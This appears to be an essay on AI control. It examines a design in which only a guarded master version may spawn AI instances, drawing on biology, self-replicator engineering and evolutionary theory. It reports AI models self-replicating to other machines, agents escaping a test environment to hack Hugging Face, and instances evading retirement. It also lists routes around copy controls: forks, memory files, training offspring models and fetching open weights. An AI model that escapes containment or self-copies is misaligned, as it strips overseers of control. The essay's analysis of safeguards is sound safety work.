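# Restricting copying to a protected master version in populations of AI systems

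## Master copies, working instances and the right to copy

In one design for running large populations of AI systems, every new copy comes from a stored master version, which a custodian guards and checks. The running copies do the work but may not make further copies. Similarly, in animals only egg and sperm cells pass genes to the next generation, while muscle and skin cells die with the body.

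The design responds to the worry that an AI able to copy itself would also copy any faults it had developed. A habit that one copy picked up on the job would pass to its copies and to theirs, and if the habit happened to produce more copies, natural selection would make it common. Goal drift is the usual name for an unintended change over time in what a system pursues. Some writers on AI lock-in (in which some feature of civilization, such as its ruling values, becomes extremely hard to change) have claimed that digital safeguards of this sort could keep an AI's goals stable for millions or even trillions of years. Judging that claim requires knowing what a copy of an AI is.

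### What a running copy consists of

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the network responds to an input. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills about 140 gigabytes. The weights stay the same while the model works, but the context changes. The context includes the conversation so far, with its instructions, documents and tool results, and the key-value cache, a working memory that the hardware builds up while processing that text. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the network stores "key" vectors, which work like index entries, and "value" vectors, which carry the information.

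Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of the key-value cache as 2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes, where L is the number of layers in the network, H the number of key-value heads in each layer, D the length of each vector, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. A typical 70-billion-weight model (80 layers, 8 heads, vectors of length 128, two bytes per number) needs 320 KiB per token. A session of 128,000 tokens needs roughly 40 GiB, close to a third as much memory as the weights. A hundred sessions of 32,000 tokens each need about 1 TiB, over seven times as much as the weights.

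In the standard arrangement, which *FlashAccel* (2026) describes, all requests share the weights and each has its own isolated cache, so providers do not load a separate set of weights for each of those sessions. A serving program gathers many requests into a batch and advances them together, and at each step the processor reads the weights from memory once for the whole batch. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much energy this sharing saves. With a 7-billion-weight model on an Nvidia H100 chip, generating one token for one request took 2.66 joules, and generating one token for each of 256 requests took 9.15 joules, about three and a half times as much.

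A session is a log of text and a cache, to which a server repeatedly applies a shared set of weights. It normally holds no weights itself, and it has no fixed location. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish the model (the function that the architecture and weights define) from the physical instance (a piece of hardware running the model) and the virtual instance (the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware). One processor can handle many conversations in parallel, and successive turns of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California. They consider which of these, if any, might be a mind. The virtual instance is the useful unit for controlling copying, and "working instance" here means roughly the same thing, one running copy of the AI with its own context, memory and tasks.

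There are two ways to create a new working instance. Someone can open a new context on weights that a server has already loaded, which takes a moment and does not move the weights. Or someone can copy the weight file to other machines and start sessions there. The provider can end the first kind of instance by closing the session, but it cannot do this to an instance on a machine it does not control.

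A checkpoint is a saved state of an AI system that an operator can restore exactly. The weights are saved as a file, while a working instance is restored mainly from its log. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service that records every model call, tool call and result in a log to which the system can only add, so that an operator can reconstruct a whole run from any point. A restored instance may still behave differently from the original. Luo and colleagues note that batched arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on which other requests share the batch, so the length of an answer can change even when the program always picks the likeliest next token.

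### Weismann's barrier

The biological half of the comparison goes back to August Weismann, a German biologist who published his theory of heredity in 1892. Charles Darwin had supposed that body cells give off small particles that travel through the blood and collect in the germ cells, which would have allowed changes in the body to reach the offspring. Weismann rejected this idea, as Zou recounts in *The Germ-Plasm*, an encyclopedia article on Weismann's book. Traits that an animal acquires during its life belong to its body cells, the soma, and only the germline passes hereditary substance to the next generation. A mutation in a muscle cell passes to the cells that descend from it but is lost when the animal dies, because the egg that starts the next animal does not descend from that muscle.

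The separation also helps protect the germline from mutations. Most mutations are harmful, and copying DNA is a major source of them. Vadlamudi and Aanen (2025), in *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?*, point out that some animals set their germline apart early in development and that it then divides only a few times, which limits copying errors.

*Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution* (Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos) defines the germline as whatever can transmit genetic information to later generations of complete individuals, and the soma as everything else, regardless of a cell's appearance, position or function. This definition carries over to software better than an anatomical one would, because a file's name or folder doesn't determine whether its contents reach new instances. In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026)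 provides a test that one could run, which is to alter one part of a reproducing system and check whether the offspring carry the alteration. If they do, the part belongs to the heritable "code"; otherwise, it belongs to the "machine", which each generation rebuilds from the code.

Weismann's barrier is not absolute even in biology. Plants do not set a germline apart early, so ordinary tissue can give rise to reproductive cells late in a plant's life, and viruses can insert their own genes into an animal's germline. In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, a mother can also pass information to her offspring through the fats in her eggs, without any change to the DNA sequence. In *An intergenerational lipid memory of the social environment in C. elegans*, Wilhelm, Chen and colleagues (2025) exposed mothers to the chemical signals of a crowded population and then kept their embryos at 28°C for 18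 hours. More of these embryos survived than in the control group. The mothers' sensory neurons had detected the signals, their intestines had changed how they processed fat, and their egg cells held about 50% more unsaturated fatty acids.

Software has no natural barrier of this kind, not even a leaky one. *Do We Need to Worry About Our Survival Versus the Mindclones?* (Rothblatt, 2010) makes this point about imagined software copies of human minds. Copying one computer's contents to another transfers the photos and files along with the applications, so for software "the germ plasm is the soma". A software being could choose to pass on only the code it started life with, whereas biology imposes that restriction. Today's language models are partly an exception, because their weights and contexts are stored separately and a new session inherits nothing from earlier ones by default. But this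 separation is a by-product of keeping serving costs low, and an engineer can copy both together whenever it is convenient, so anyone who wants a dependable barrier has to build it.

### Four rules

Some terms first. The master version is the protected, verified copy of the weights from which all new instances come. Copy authority is the power to bring a new instance into being, and in this design only the custodian of the master version holds it. Four rules then define the design:

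1. No self-copying: a working instance cannot create another instance.
2. Master only: every new instance comes from the master version.
3. Check before use: the custodian verifies the master before making an instance from it.
4. One channel for changes: any change to the master passes through a single controlled procedure.

Each rule has precedents in earlier work on machines, robots or computer security, though no single publication seems to set out all four. The rules cover different cases. For example, a human operator who duplicates a working instance along with its memories obeys the ban on self-copying but breaks the master-only rule. The check before use matters because a damaged master would damage every instance made from it. However, the check can confirm only that the file is the one the custodian approved, so it would not detect an unwise approval. The single channel allows repairs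 and improvements while giving the people guarding the system one place to watch.

Under these rules, a working instance does not reproduce in Doubrovinski's sense, which requires, among other things, that removing the machine stops the copying of its code. If every working instance were deleted, the custodian could still start a new population from the master copy.

The word "cannot" in the no-self-copying rule may mean that an instance lacks permission to copy, because it has been instructed or trained not to, or that it lacks the ability, because nothing it can do would produce a copy. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its developer guide to subagents, which are separate instances that a main agent starts for parts of a task. Its model Claude Opus 5 hands work to subagents more readily than earlier models did, and a developer can add an instruction against this. Anthropic warns that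 such an instruction "only steers Claude" and advises also setting hard limits on how deeply subagents nest, how many run at once and how much the whole job spends. The surrounding software enforces those limits whatever the model does. A developer can also leave a tool out of the session entirely.

A ban on copying that works through permission is not enough for this design, because it relies on the instance's goals, and the ban is supposed to contain drift in those goals. An instance that had drifted towards copying itself would be the least likely to respect the ban. Removing the ability to copy means keeping the weight file out of the instance's reach and using signatures and specialised hardware to deny it computers on which a copy could run.

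### Hard cases

An agent can start a subagent through an official service. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent runs in its own context window, and an operator can deny the agent the tool that starts subagents. An ordinary subagent begins without the parent's conversation. The parent sends a request with a prompt, and the service opens a new context on the stored weights. If the service can refuse, the custodian keeps copy authority and the arrangement follows all four rules. If the service grants every request, the agent effectively holds copy authority, and the ban on self-copying no longer has any effect. Subagents can start subagents of their own, so one prompt can produce a whole tree of them, and caps on depth and number keep the ban in force.

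A "fork" is harder to classify. Anthropic's guide uses the term for a subagent that copies the conversation so far, and in current versions Claude can start one unless the developer adds a rule to prevent it. The fork gets its weights from the master and its context from the instance that started it. It therefore complies with a master-only rule that covers just weights, but not with one meant to prevent copies from inheriting what a working instance has acquired.

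The same ambiguity arises when an agent writes a long memory file for its successor. The successor comes from a verified, unaltered master, so the agent has followed the letter of every rule. But changing a line in the file changes how the successor behaves, and under Doubrovinski's test that change is heritable if the successor passes the line on to the next instance. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos's term "partitioned propagation" fits this case. It describes genetic material that enters another germline without carrying enough information to rebuild the donor. The worm's fatty acids may be the closer parallel, since they are passed on alongside the genes, much as the file is passed on alongside the copy of the master.

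*Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) sets a different limit on what agents inherit. In its system for personal agents, a "body" of code, prompts, tools and skills passes to descendants, and a human decides which changes enter the body. Credentials and memories, which would include a private memory file, stay behind. The weights are not part of the body, because the agents call an outside model. But any compatible descendant can serve as the parent of the next, and the prototype produced a line of four agents, each made from the one before. This breaks the rule that only the master may be copied, even though memories are not passed on. In the master-copy design, it makes sense to treat a memory file as part of what a new instance inherits and send it through the controlled channel, because banning such files outright would seriously hinder any project longer than one session.

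An agent could also train a smaller model on its own outputs. This copies none of the master's weights, and the check on the master will pass because the master has not changed. The ban on self-copying therefore has to cover any AI system that an instance creates. If it exempted the smaller model as a different AI rather than an "instance", an agent could pass on its acquired traits to as many successors as it had the resources to train. Under the broader ban, the agent breaks both that rule and the master-only rule. This kind of replication is practicable. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote a "genome" that built and trained offspring, and the offspring output the genome again, with heritable mutations, over several generations. Locking away the weight file does not prevent this, so the custodian would have to control the agent's access to computing power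 and training tools. If the custodian instead runs the training, checks the result and stores it as the master of a new line, the four rules hold for that line.

The last case is a published open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Luo and colleagues ran seven such models on their own processors, among them versions of Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss. Everyone with suitable hardware has copy authority. The check before use is still possible, because a downloader can compare the file with a fingerprint from the publisher. The master-only rule and the single channel cannot be enforced, since any downloader can alter the weights and start instances from the altered version, and the publisher cannot recall the files. Publication does not by itself break the ban on self-copying, because people do the copying, but it greatly weakens the ban. An instance with internet access could fetch its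 own weights from a public site, and only a lack of hardware to run them on would stop it. An organisation can still apply all four rules to a population run from its own guarded copy of an open model, but those rules will not bind any other copy of the same weights.

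## Earlier designs that took copying away from the working machine

Designers of machines that build other machines worried about runaway copying long before large language models existed. In most of their schemes, the machine helps make its successors but can't make them alone, because the designer withholds something it needs, such as the instructions, the factory or a scarce raw material.

### Replicators that store no instructions

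A self-replicating machine normally carries a description of itself, which it follows to build a second machine and then copies into it. In the broadcast architecture, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed for molecular-scale manufacturing, the machine carries no description. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the machine as a remote-controlled manipulator. An outside source sends it instructions one at a time until it has assembled a second manipulator that responds to the same signals. The cycle repeats until there are as many manipulators as the operator wants. The operator then changes the instructions, and the whole population switches to making products.

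The design is attractive partly because the machines are simple, needing neither a computer nor a memory. Laing, an earlier theorist of self-reproducing automata, had noted that designers can leave out some of a machine's structure if they make the signals to it richer. The design also has a safety benefit, because copying stops when the broadcast stops. A damaged manipulator has no stored instructions to corrupt and pass on, although it may still build its own physical defects into the next machine. A chatbot session is similar in that it holds no weights of its own. The drawback in both cases is dependence on the sender, whose mistakes reach every machine at once.

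The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with nanotechnology, proposed encrypting the instructions of replicators that carry their own, so that one flipped bit scrambles the whole text. Without encryption, a one-bit copying error might change a single step of the construction. The resulting machine might still work, slightly differently, and pass the change on to the machines it builds. With encryption, the machine copies the encrypted text, and an error there turns the instructions into unusable noise when the next machine decrypts them. The proposal needs an encryption method in which every part of the output depends on every part of the input. With many common methods, an error in the encrypted text spoils only a bit or a block or two of the decrypted text.

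A checksum, a short number computed from the whole text, does a similar job with fewer resources. The replication program recomputes it before building. Freitas and Merkle explain that if the numbers differ, construction halts, or the machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. They point to a natural counterpart in *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism that deletes up to 15% of the DNA in its working nucleus at each replication cycle and can remove foreign genes in the process. A checksum has weaknesses that the encryption scheme avoids. A fault in the comparison step could let every later mutant through, and anyone who deliberately edits the text can compute a new checksum to match. The second weakness hardly matters for a robot arm that makes random errors, but it would matter a great deal for an AI agent that can write code.

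Encryption and checksums both leave the machine able to copy itself. A replicator with a perfect checksum can still multiply as fast as its materials allow, and only loses the ability to produce working variants. Freitas and Merkle want designs in which small changes reliably produce machines that fail. They quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that deliberate human designs tend to break this way, while evolved organisms tolerate small changes because small changes produced them. Neural networks are more like the organisms. Training reaches the final weights through a long series of small adjustments, and a model with slightly altered weights usually still works. A custodian of AI weights therefore can't rely on altered models to fail on their own, and has to add a check that makes them fail.

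### A birth clinic for robots

Ágoston Eiben, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, works on robots that evolve. A ban on variation would defeat the purpose, so the safeguard has to come at a different point. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) divides robot reproduction into two steps. First, a computer produces a new genotype, the digital specification of a robot, by mixing the specifications of two parents or randomly altering that of one. Then a facility builds the body. 3D printers make some parts, and robot arms fetch others (processors, batteries, sensors, motors) from a store and assemble the whole. The facility then installs the software and switches the robot on.

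Eiben puts the control at the building step, the only step that requires a factory. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben describe a version called the EvoSphere. It has a "birth clinic" where robots are built, a nursery where new robots learn to use their bodies, and an arena where those that do their job well earn the right to reproduce. Genotypes may recombine freely, but a single centre builds all the bodies. Human operators there have a kill switch that ends reproduction, and with it evolution. Robots already at work carry on, so recalling a bad generation would take some other mechanism.

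Eiben and colleagues note that staff at such a centre can also count the robots, cap the number built each day and test each newborn before releasing it. These measures directly address what the researchers call multiplication risk, in which a large population strips an area of resources. They help less with maladaptation, where a trait serves the robot's task but harms people. The researchers' examples are robots that dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. A safety test would catch such behaviour only if somebody had thought to look for it or the robot happened to do it during the test.

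Eiben and colleagues also consider how an evolving population might get round the centre. They think it very unlikely but conceivable that robots would find another way to reproduce, and suggest making them depend on an ingredient whose supply humans control. They find it more realistic that robots would stop sharing data about their operation, and propose a mandatory recorder like an aircraft's black box. Designers could also try to build robots with no wish to reproduce independently. But evolution can change a robot's values, so Eiben and colleagues would want to verify them again in every new robot.

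Building a robot's body takes hours of work with specialised equipment. Software has no comparable bottleneck, because any sufficiently powerful computer can serve as its body. A birth clinic for AI would therefore have to control the hardware as well as the file of weights.

### Replicators on the Moon

Alex Ellery, a space engineer who co-wrote *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, has been developing a self-replicating machine to build infrastructure on the Moon from local materials. The paper, whose latest references date from 2018, is about how to keep such machines from multiplying or changing out of control. It sorts the options by where production takes place and whether the copies vary.

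| | Central production | Distributed production |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical copies** | Conventional factory | Self-replicators without evolutionary variation |
| **Mutated copies** | EvoSphere | Self-replicators with evolutionary variation |

Producing a population of AI instances from one master version is like running a conventional factory, which makes many copies of one approved design and inspects them before they leave. The broadcast architecture is harder to classify because its machines build one another, but the design stays in one central place. The EvoSphere lets designs recombine freely but builds them in a central workshop. An AI custodian would be following Merkle's broadcast architecture by guarding the weights but letting them run on anyone's computers, and Eiben's EvoSphere by letting anyone modify the weights but controlling the computers.

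Ellery and Eiben borrow their approach from naval air defence, which relies on several layers because any one may fail. They would keep several copies of the machine's "genes" and protect them with error-correcting codes, so that few copying errors survive. They would also fix the weights of the neural networks that control the machines, to prevent learning during operation. They admit that this creates a difficulty, because the machines print their own analogue circuits, no two of which come out exactly alike, and the ban on learning also rules out fine-tuning the weights to compensate. The machines could receive messages but not send them to one another, so they could not pool their computing power. A counter could end each line after a set number of generations, much as the shortening of chromosome tips limits how often a cell divides.

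Two kill switches back up these layers by cutting off materials the machines need. The first could cut off salt, which would come from Earth because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without these elements, the machines cannot make silicone plastics, some of the magnets for their motors, or the electrolyte for refining metals. The second could cut off tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which a central supplier at the lunar south pole would provide from asteroid material. Without them, the machines could not make tool steel, for example, or the cathodes in the vacuum tubes that serve as their electronics. Ellery and Eiben note that the salt switch would not work on Mars and warn that central supply hubs become traffic bottlenecks as the population grows.

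Their most aggressive safeguard is to build every replicator at a central plant, but they reject it as impractical because it gives up exponential growth. If each machine makes two others per generation and keeps working, the population triples every generation. Their lunar plan has thirteen generations, which gives about two million machines. A single plant making two machines per generation would make 26 in the same time.

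This objection is much weaker for AI software. A lunar replicator is itself a factory, so a ban on reproduction removes most of its usefulness. An AI instance is useful for the work it does, and the number of instances depends on how many chips are available, regardless of who starts them. A custodian who can start new instances as fast as chips come online therefore doesn't slow growth. The objection becomes stronger if AI systems run the factories that make the chips, or if they work so far from the custodian that requests take years to arrive.

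Ellery and Eiben end by discussing whether designers could let replicators learn and evolve within limits. They write that partial control is worse than none, "because it offers an illusion of control where there is none". This is awkward because they have just set aside the most complete form of control on their list, and they say that some evolutionary divergence in a growing population looks inevitable. Their layers would slow that divergence, perhaps by a very large factor, but whether this counts as control depends on how long the machines have to run.

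### Fresh copies of a tested worker

The idea of regularly replacing workers with new copies comes from discussions of whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would reproduce a particular human brain in software closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, starts from the observation that people work better when they are rested and undistracted. An employer could save an emulated worker's state regularly, find the moment of peak performance, and run a copy from that moment whenever a short task came up. After the task, the employer would delete the copy and give its computing power to a fresh one. Shulman guesses that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour or so.

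The same procedure could produce workers with known loyalties. Before putting a saved state into service, the employer would run copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations and inspect the software directly. All later copies start with the motives that the tests found. Experience might change them, so each copy works only for a short period before a fresh copy of the same state replaces it. Shulman relies on workers who consent to deletion for the sake of a shared goal, and calls a group of such workers a superorganism. (Whether anyone should create and end lives on these terms is a question of its own.)

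This is the closest of the older proposals to the master-copy design, though Shulman does not always use a single master. For jobs that require learning, a copy would first study the material, and the employer would then save a snapshot of it and run further copies from that, so a working copy would become the parent of others. Shulman also imagines training thousands or millions of copies by different methods, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. The population then evolves under the employer's selection, and the short working lives protect its values only between one template and the next.

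Shulman's paper is largely about what such a workforce would make possible. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one mind, enough to assign an official to every resident. It could use them to prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution, or equally to create what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Two states that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams from copies of both sides' officials. Regularly returning the teams to their saved states would keep the inspectors loyal, and each country could admit them with less fear that they would carry military secrets home.

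Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about emulations, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks a single central mind that permits only brief copies would innovate much less. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that does best on average may be much worse at each job than the copy that specializes in it.

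Hanson also doubts that values can be kept constant easily. In a large mind, they may be hard to separate from everything else, so finding and removing differences would take a lot of work. He reads Shulman as treating a mind's values like a small file that many minds can easily share. Human organisations show the same pattern, with teams and firms sharing values more fully than nations do. Hanson expects property rights, contracts and trade to provide most of the coordination that Shulman wants, with emulations agreeing before their creation to the terms on which their lives will end.

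The objection about learning applies directly to AI systems that restart from a fixed master, and an operator who never updates the master will soon run into the problem. The objection about values is less damaging. Identical copies of a saved state do not need a separate file of values, because copying the whole mind copies its values wherever they are stored. The difficulty Hanson describes arises once the copies have diverged, and Shulman's answer is to delete them before they diverge far. Hanson grants that all the workers in some range of tasks may be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they will find it easier to agree on values. This suggests a workforce with a separate master for each trade, but Hanson sees no reason why it should grow into an organisation the size of a civilisation.

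### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that applied the evolutionary argument to present-day AI. The paper concerns "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. In what they call a breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, an artificial world in which small programs compete for memory and processing time, illustrates the ecosystem scenario. Parasites that nobody had designed evolved there, followed by parasites of those parasites.

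*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, calls for humans to keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems and says that control has to be "absolute and complete". The reasoning comes from antibiotics and pesticides. When a measure stops most of a population from reproducing, the members that can evade it multiply, so imperfect control selects for the ability to escape. AI systems could also change faster than bacteria do, because they can pass on what they have learned and redesign themselves deliberately. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this with bacteria that pick up ready-made resistance genes from unrelated species. An AI could work out what it needs in order to spread and look for the code.

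Maarten Boudry, a philosopher, thinks this overstates how close the danger is. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) had already argued that AI systems resemble domesticated animals, since developers select them for obedience and helpfulness, and that such selection need not favour selfishness. Boudry's PNAS commentary condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the successful ones have offspring. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that it is a breeding programme, because humans choose the tests that determine which agents reproduce.

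Müller and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with farm animals. They argue that breeders select cattle and crops for traits that have no bearing on control, such as the taste of the milk, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which erodes the advantage that keeps humans in charge. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. That is true, but chess programs can only choose moves in a closed game, so they are weak evidence about agents that write software and operate other computers.

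They also disagree about open-weight models. Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can copy and alter a model, and users, competitors and criminals all favour different traits, the result looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry compares it to dog breeding, which for centuries had thousands of breeders and no central plan. In this view, bad actors may breed harmful AIs, but they still do so for human purposes. Boudry's point about who does the selecting is fair, but a custodian would still have lost control over copying.

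Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026), which invokes the precautionary principle that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that breeders of complex AI can evaluate only its outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. They also argue that deception gives an AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain further capabilities, including replication. In experiments, AI models have already copied themselves to other machines, in some cases without explicit prompting. Müller and colleagues do not attribute this to evolution, but they say it opens a path to the ecosystem scenario.

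In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry rejects the appeal to precaution because it counts the risks of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Boudry also defends judging AI by its behaviour, since breeders judged dogs that way for millennia without knowing any genetics. Boudry regards apparent deception in a language model as an imitation of human text, because the model's survival does not depend on whether anyone believes it. But a capable AI, unlike a dog, might recognise a temperament test and behave accordingly. A reader's comment below the essay also cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents had never bred in the wild, so domestication in Boudry's sense evidently does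 not guarantee that a system stays where its owners put it.

The two sides are closer on policy than their exchange makes them sound. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but considers it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or through malice, and expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. Müller and colleagues do not want to rely on winning that contest. Neither side extends the argument about outward behaviour to the master version, but its custodian also has to judge it by tests, so strict control over copying would preserve whatever those tests missed.

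A second commentary asks how a regulator would know which scenario it was looking at. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether an AI system, together with the software around it, forms a working evolutionary loop. They would check for five properties:

- the ability to replicate or start new instances without human involvement
- prompts, memories, tools, code or other features that persist and pass to successors
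- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging models
- selection pressures, whether from benchmarks, market performance or evading control
- access to the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or institutions

They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and subagents during one continuous run. Someone who tested only the underlying model would learn little about what such an agent might become.

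In their commentary, Rana and Singh would allow a system to be released only under explicit conditions. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, each variant would carry a signature that its issuer could revoke, and operators would run shutdown tests. They call for measurable thresholds, but most of these conditions are flat prohibitions, and they do not say how much persistence or variation would be too much. Their requirement for lineage records is more immediately usable. Developers would have to record the ancestry of models, prompts, memory states and tool libraries, including the memory files that agents leave for their successors.

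## What the restriction does to natural selection

The case for preventing working instances from leaving copies depends on a claim about natural selection: a trait that an instance acquires on the job cannot spread if that instance leaves no copies. George Price published an equation in 1970 that can be used to check this claim and find its gaps.

### Selection and transmission

The Price equation describes how the average of some trait changes from one generation to the next:

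change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the amount of the trait in a parent, and w is the parent's relative fitness, its number of offspring divided by the average number per parent. Δz is the average amount of the trait in its offspring minus the amount in the parent. Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together, and E is the average over all parents.

*The genetical theory of multilevel selection* defines the first term, selection, as the change that occurs because some parents have more offspring than others. The second, transmission, is the change that occurs because offspring do not perfectly resemble their parents. *Price's equation made clear* uses "transmission" for every change that does not come from shifting frequencies, which can include deliberate edits as well as accidents.

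Working instances cannot be treated as parents. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* defines relative fitness as offspring count divided by the population's mean, which is zero divided by zero if no instance has offspring. The master version is the only parent, so there is no variation among parents, and the selection term, which is the covariance between fitness and trait, is exactly zero.

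It takes two of the four rules to achieve this. The ban on self-copying stops instances from becoming parents by their own efforts, and the master-only rule stops anyone else from making them parents. Without the second rule, an operator's duplicates could differ as parents, and selection could start again. (It can also return if the custodian keeps several candidate masters and promotes whichever performs best.)

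The other two rules affect the transmission term, which for a single parent is the difference between the new instances and the master. The check before use removes accidental differences, such as those caused by a corrupted file, while the single channel for changes leaves deliberate ones in place. When the custodian updates the master, the whole population changes by the size of the update.

### A habit with a copying advantage

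Suppose AI instances copy themselves in rounds while their total number stays fixed, and 1% of them have a habit that makes them leave 1.1 copies for every copy an ordinary instance leaves. The copies are perfect, so the transmission term is zero. Let z be 1 for an instance with the habit and 0 for any other, so the average of z is the habit's share of the population. In the first round the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 ÷ 1.001, or about 0.001, so the share rises from 1% to just under 1.1%.

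The covariance grows as the two types approach equal numbers, and at an even split the habit gains 2.4 percentage points a round. The ratio of holders to others rises by 10% every round. It starts at 1 to 99, passes 1 to 1 in round 49, and reaches about 139 to 1 after 100 rounds, when holders make up 99.3% of the population.

If a custodian makes every instance from a master without the habit, the habit's copying advantage has no effect, because instances that have the habit are never copied. The habit can appear only when an instance picks it up at work, and it lasts only as long as that instance does. If an instance without the habit has a chance u of picking it up each round, and then keeps running for L rounds on average, the share of instances with the habit settles at uL ÷ (1 + uL), where new holders balance retiring ones. With u at 0.1% and L at ten rounds, the share is about 1%.

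| Round | Self-copying, 10% copying advantage | Master only, holders last 10 rounds | Master only, holders last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 9.9% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 54% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 1% | 2.0% |

The last column covers a habit that helps an instance avoid retirement, perhaps by making it look busy. If instances with the habit last twice as long, their share of the population roughly doubles and then stays constant.

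Under the formula, the copying rules also do little good in two cases. If nobody ever retires the holders, L has no limit and the share creeps towards 100% even without copying, so the design also needs a limit on how long instances run. And if something in their shared working conditions gave every instance a 50% chance per round of acquiring the habit, five in six would have it at any moment (with L still at ten), and removing selection would not help because selection plays no part in this.

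### What cumulative selection needs

Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, once compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to "trying to get rid of gravitation". In Metzger's view, limited resources and competitors that can pass on characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that the useful question is how much pressure. Enough of it to build complex adaptations comes from having all of the following:

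- entities that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a persistent correlation between the characteristics and reproduction
- characteristics that descendants inherit accurately over many generations
- frequent births of a sizeable fraction of the breeding population
- many repetitions with all of this still true

Corporations compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but a spinoff resembles its parent only loosely. After four generations or so, little of the original is left, so the effects of selection can't build up. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene that gives a 3% advantage can therefore keep its identity through the 768 generations that Yudkowsky allows for it to spread, and other genes that depend on it can then evolve. But a new mutation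 of that kind has only about a 6% chance of taking over, because most die out by chance while they are rare. The worked example skips this stage by starting at 1%.

AI instances that copied themselves could meet every condition on the list. Files copy exactly, and starting a session takes moments. Variation is the condition most likely to fail, since an agent that copies only its unaltered weights passes on nothing it has learned. Freitas and Merkle cite a distinction under which replicators that multiply and breed true but never vary are "units of selection" but not yet "units of evolution". An agent that also copied its context, or fine-tuned its weights before copying them, would introduce variation.

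Under the master-copy rules, the first condition fails, and the conditions about reproduction and inheritance fail with it. A weaker form of selection remains, because a custodian who shuts down misbehaving instances will have a better-behaved population at any given moment. Yudkowsky compares this to stars. Stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible tonight, but the survivors do not pass their stability on to new stars. Likewise, the next instance copied from the master will start out no better behaved than the last one did.

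### Why bodies have sterile workers

If separating germline from soma is useful, evolution ought to produce the separation under the right conditions. Chase (2014), in *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?*, points out that this process is usually too slow to observe in living cells. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, observed it in software. They hypothesized that organisms keep germ cells idle because work damages DNA. In living cells, energy production causes this damage by releasing reactive oxygen compounds.

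The simulated world held 400 digital organisms, each a colony of up to 25 cells. Every cell was a small program that could copy itself within the colony, exchange messages with its neighbours and compute nine logic functions. Computing these functions earned the colony resources. Once it had enough, the software picked one of its eligible cells at random to found a new colony, which replaced an existing one. Eight of the functions were "dirty", meaning that each time a cell computed one, every instruction in its program had a set chance of mutating. Mutation could also add an instruction that barred a cell and all its descendants from founding colonies.

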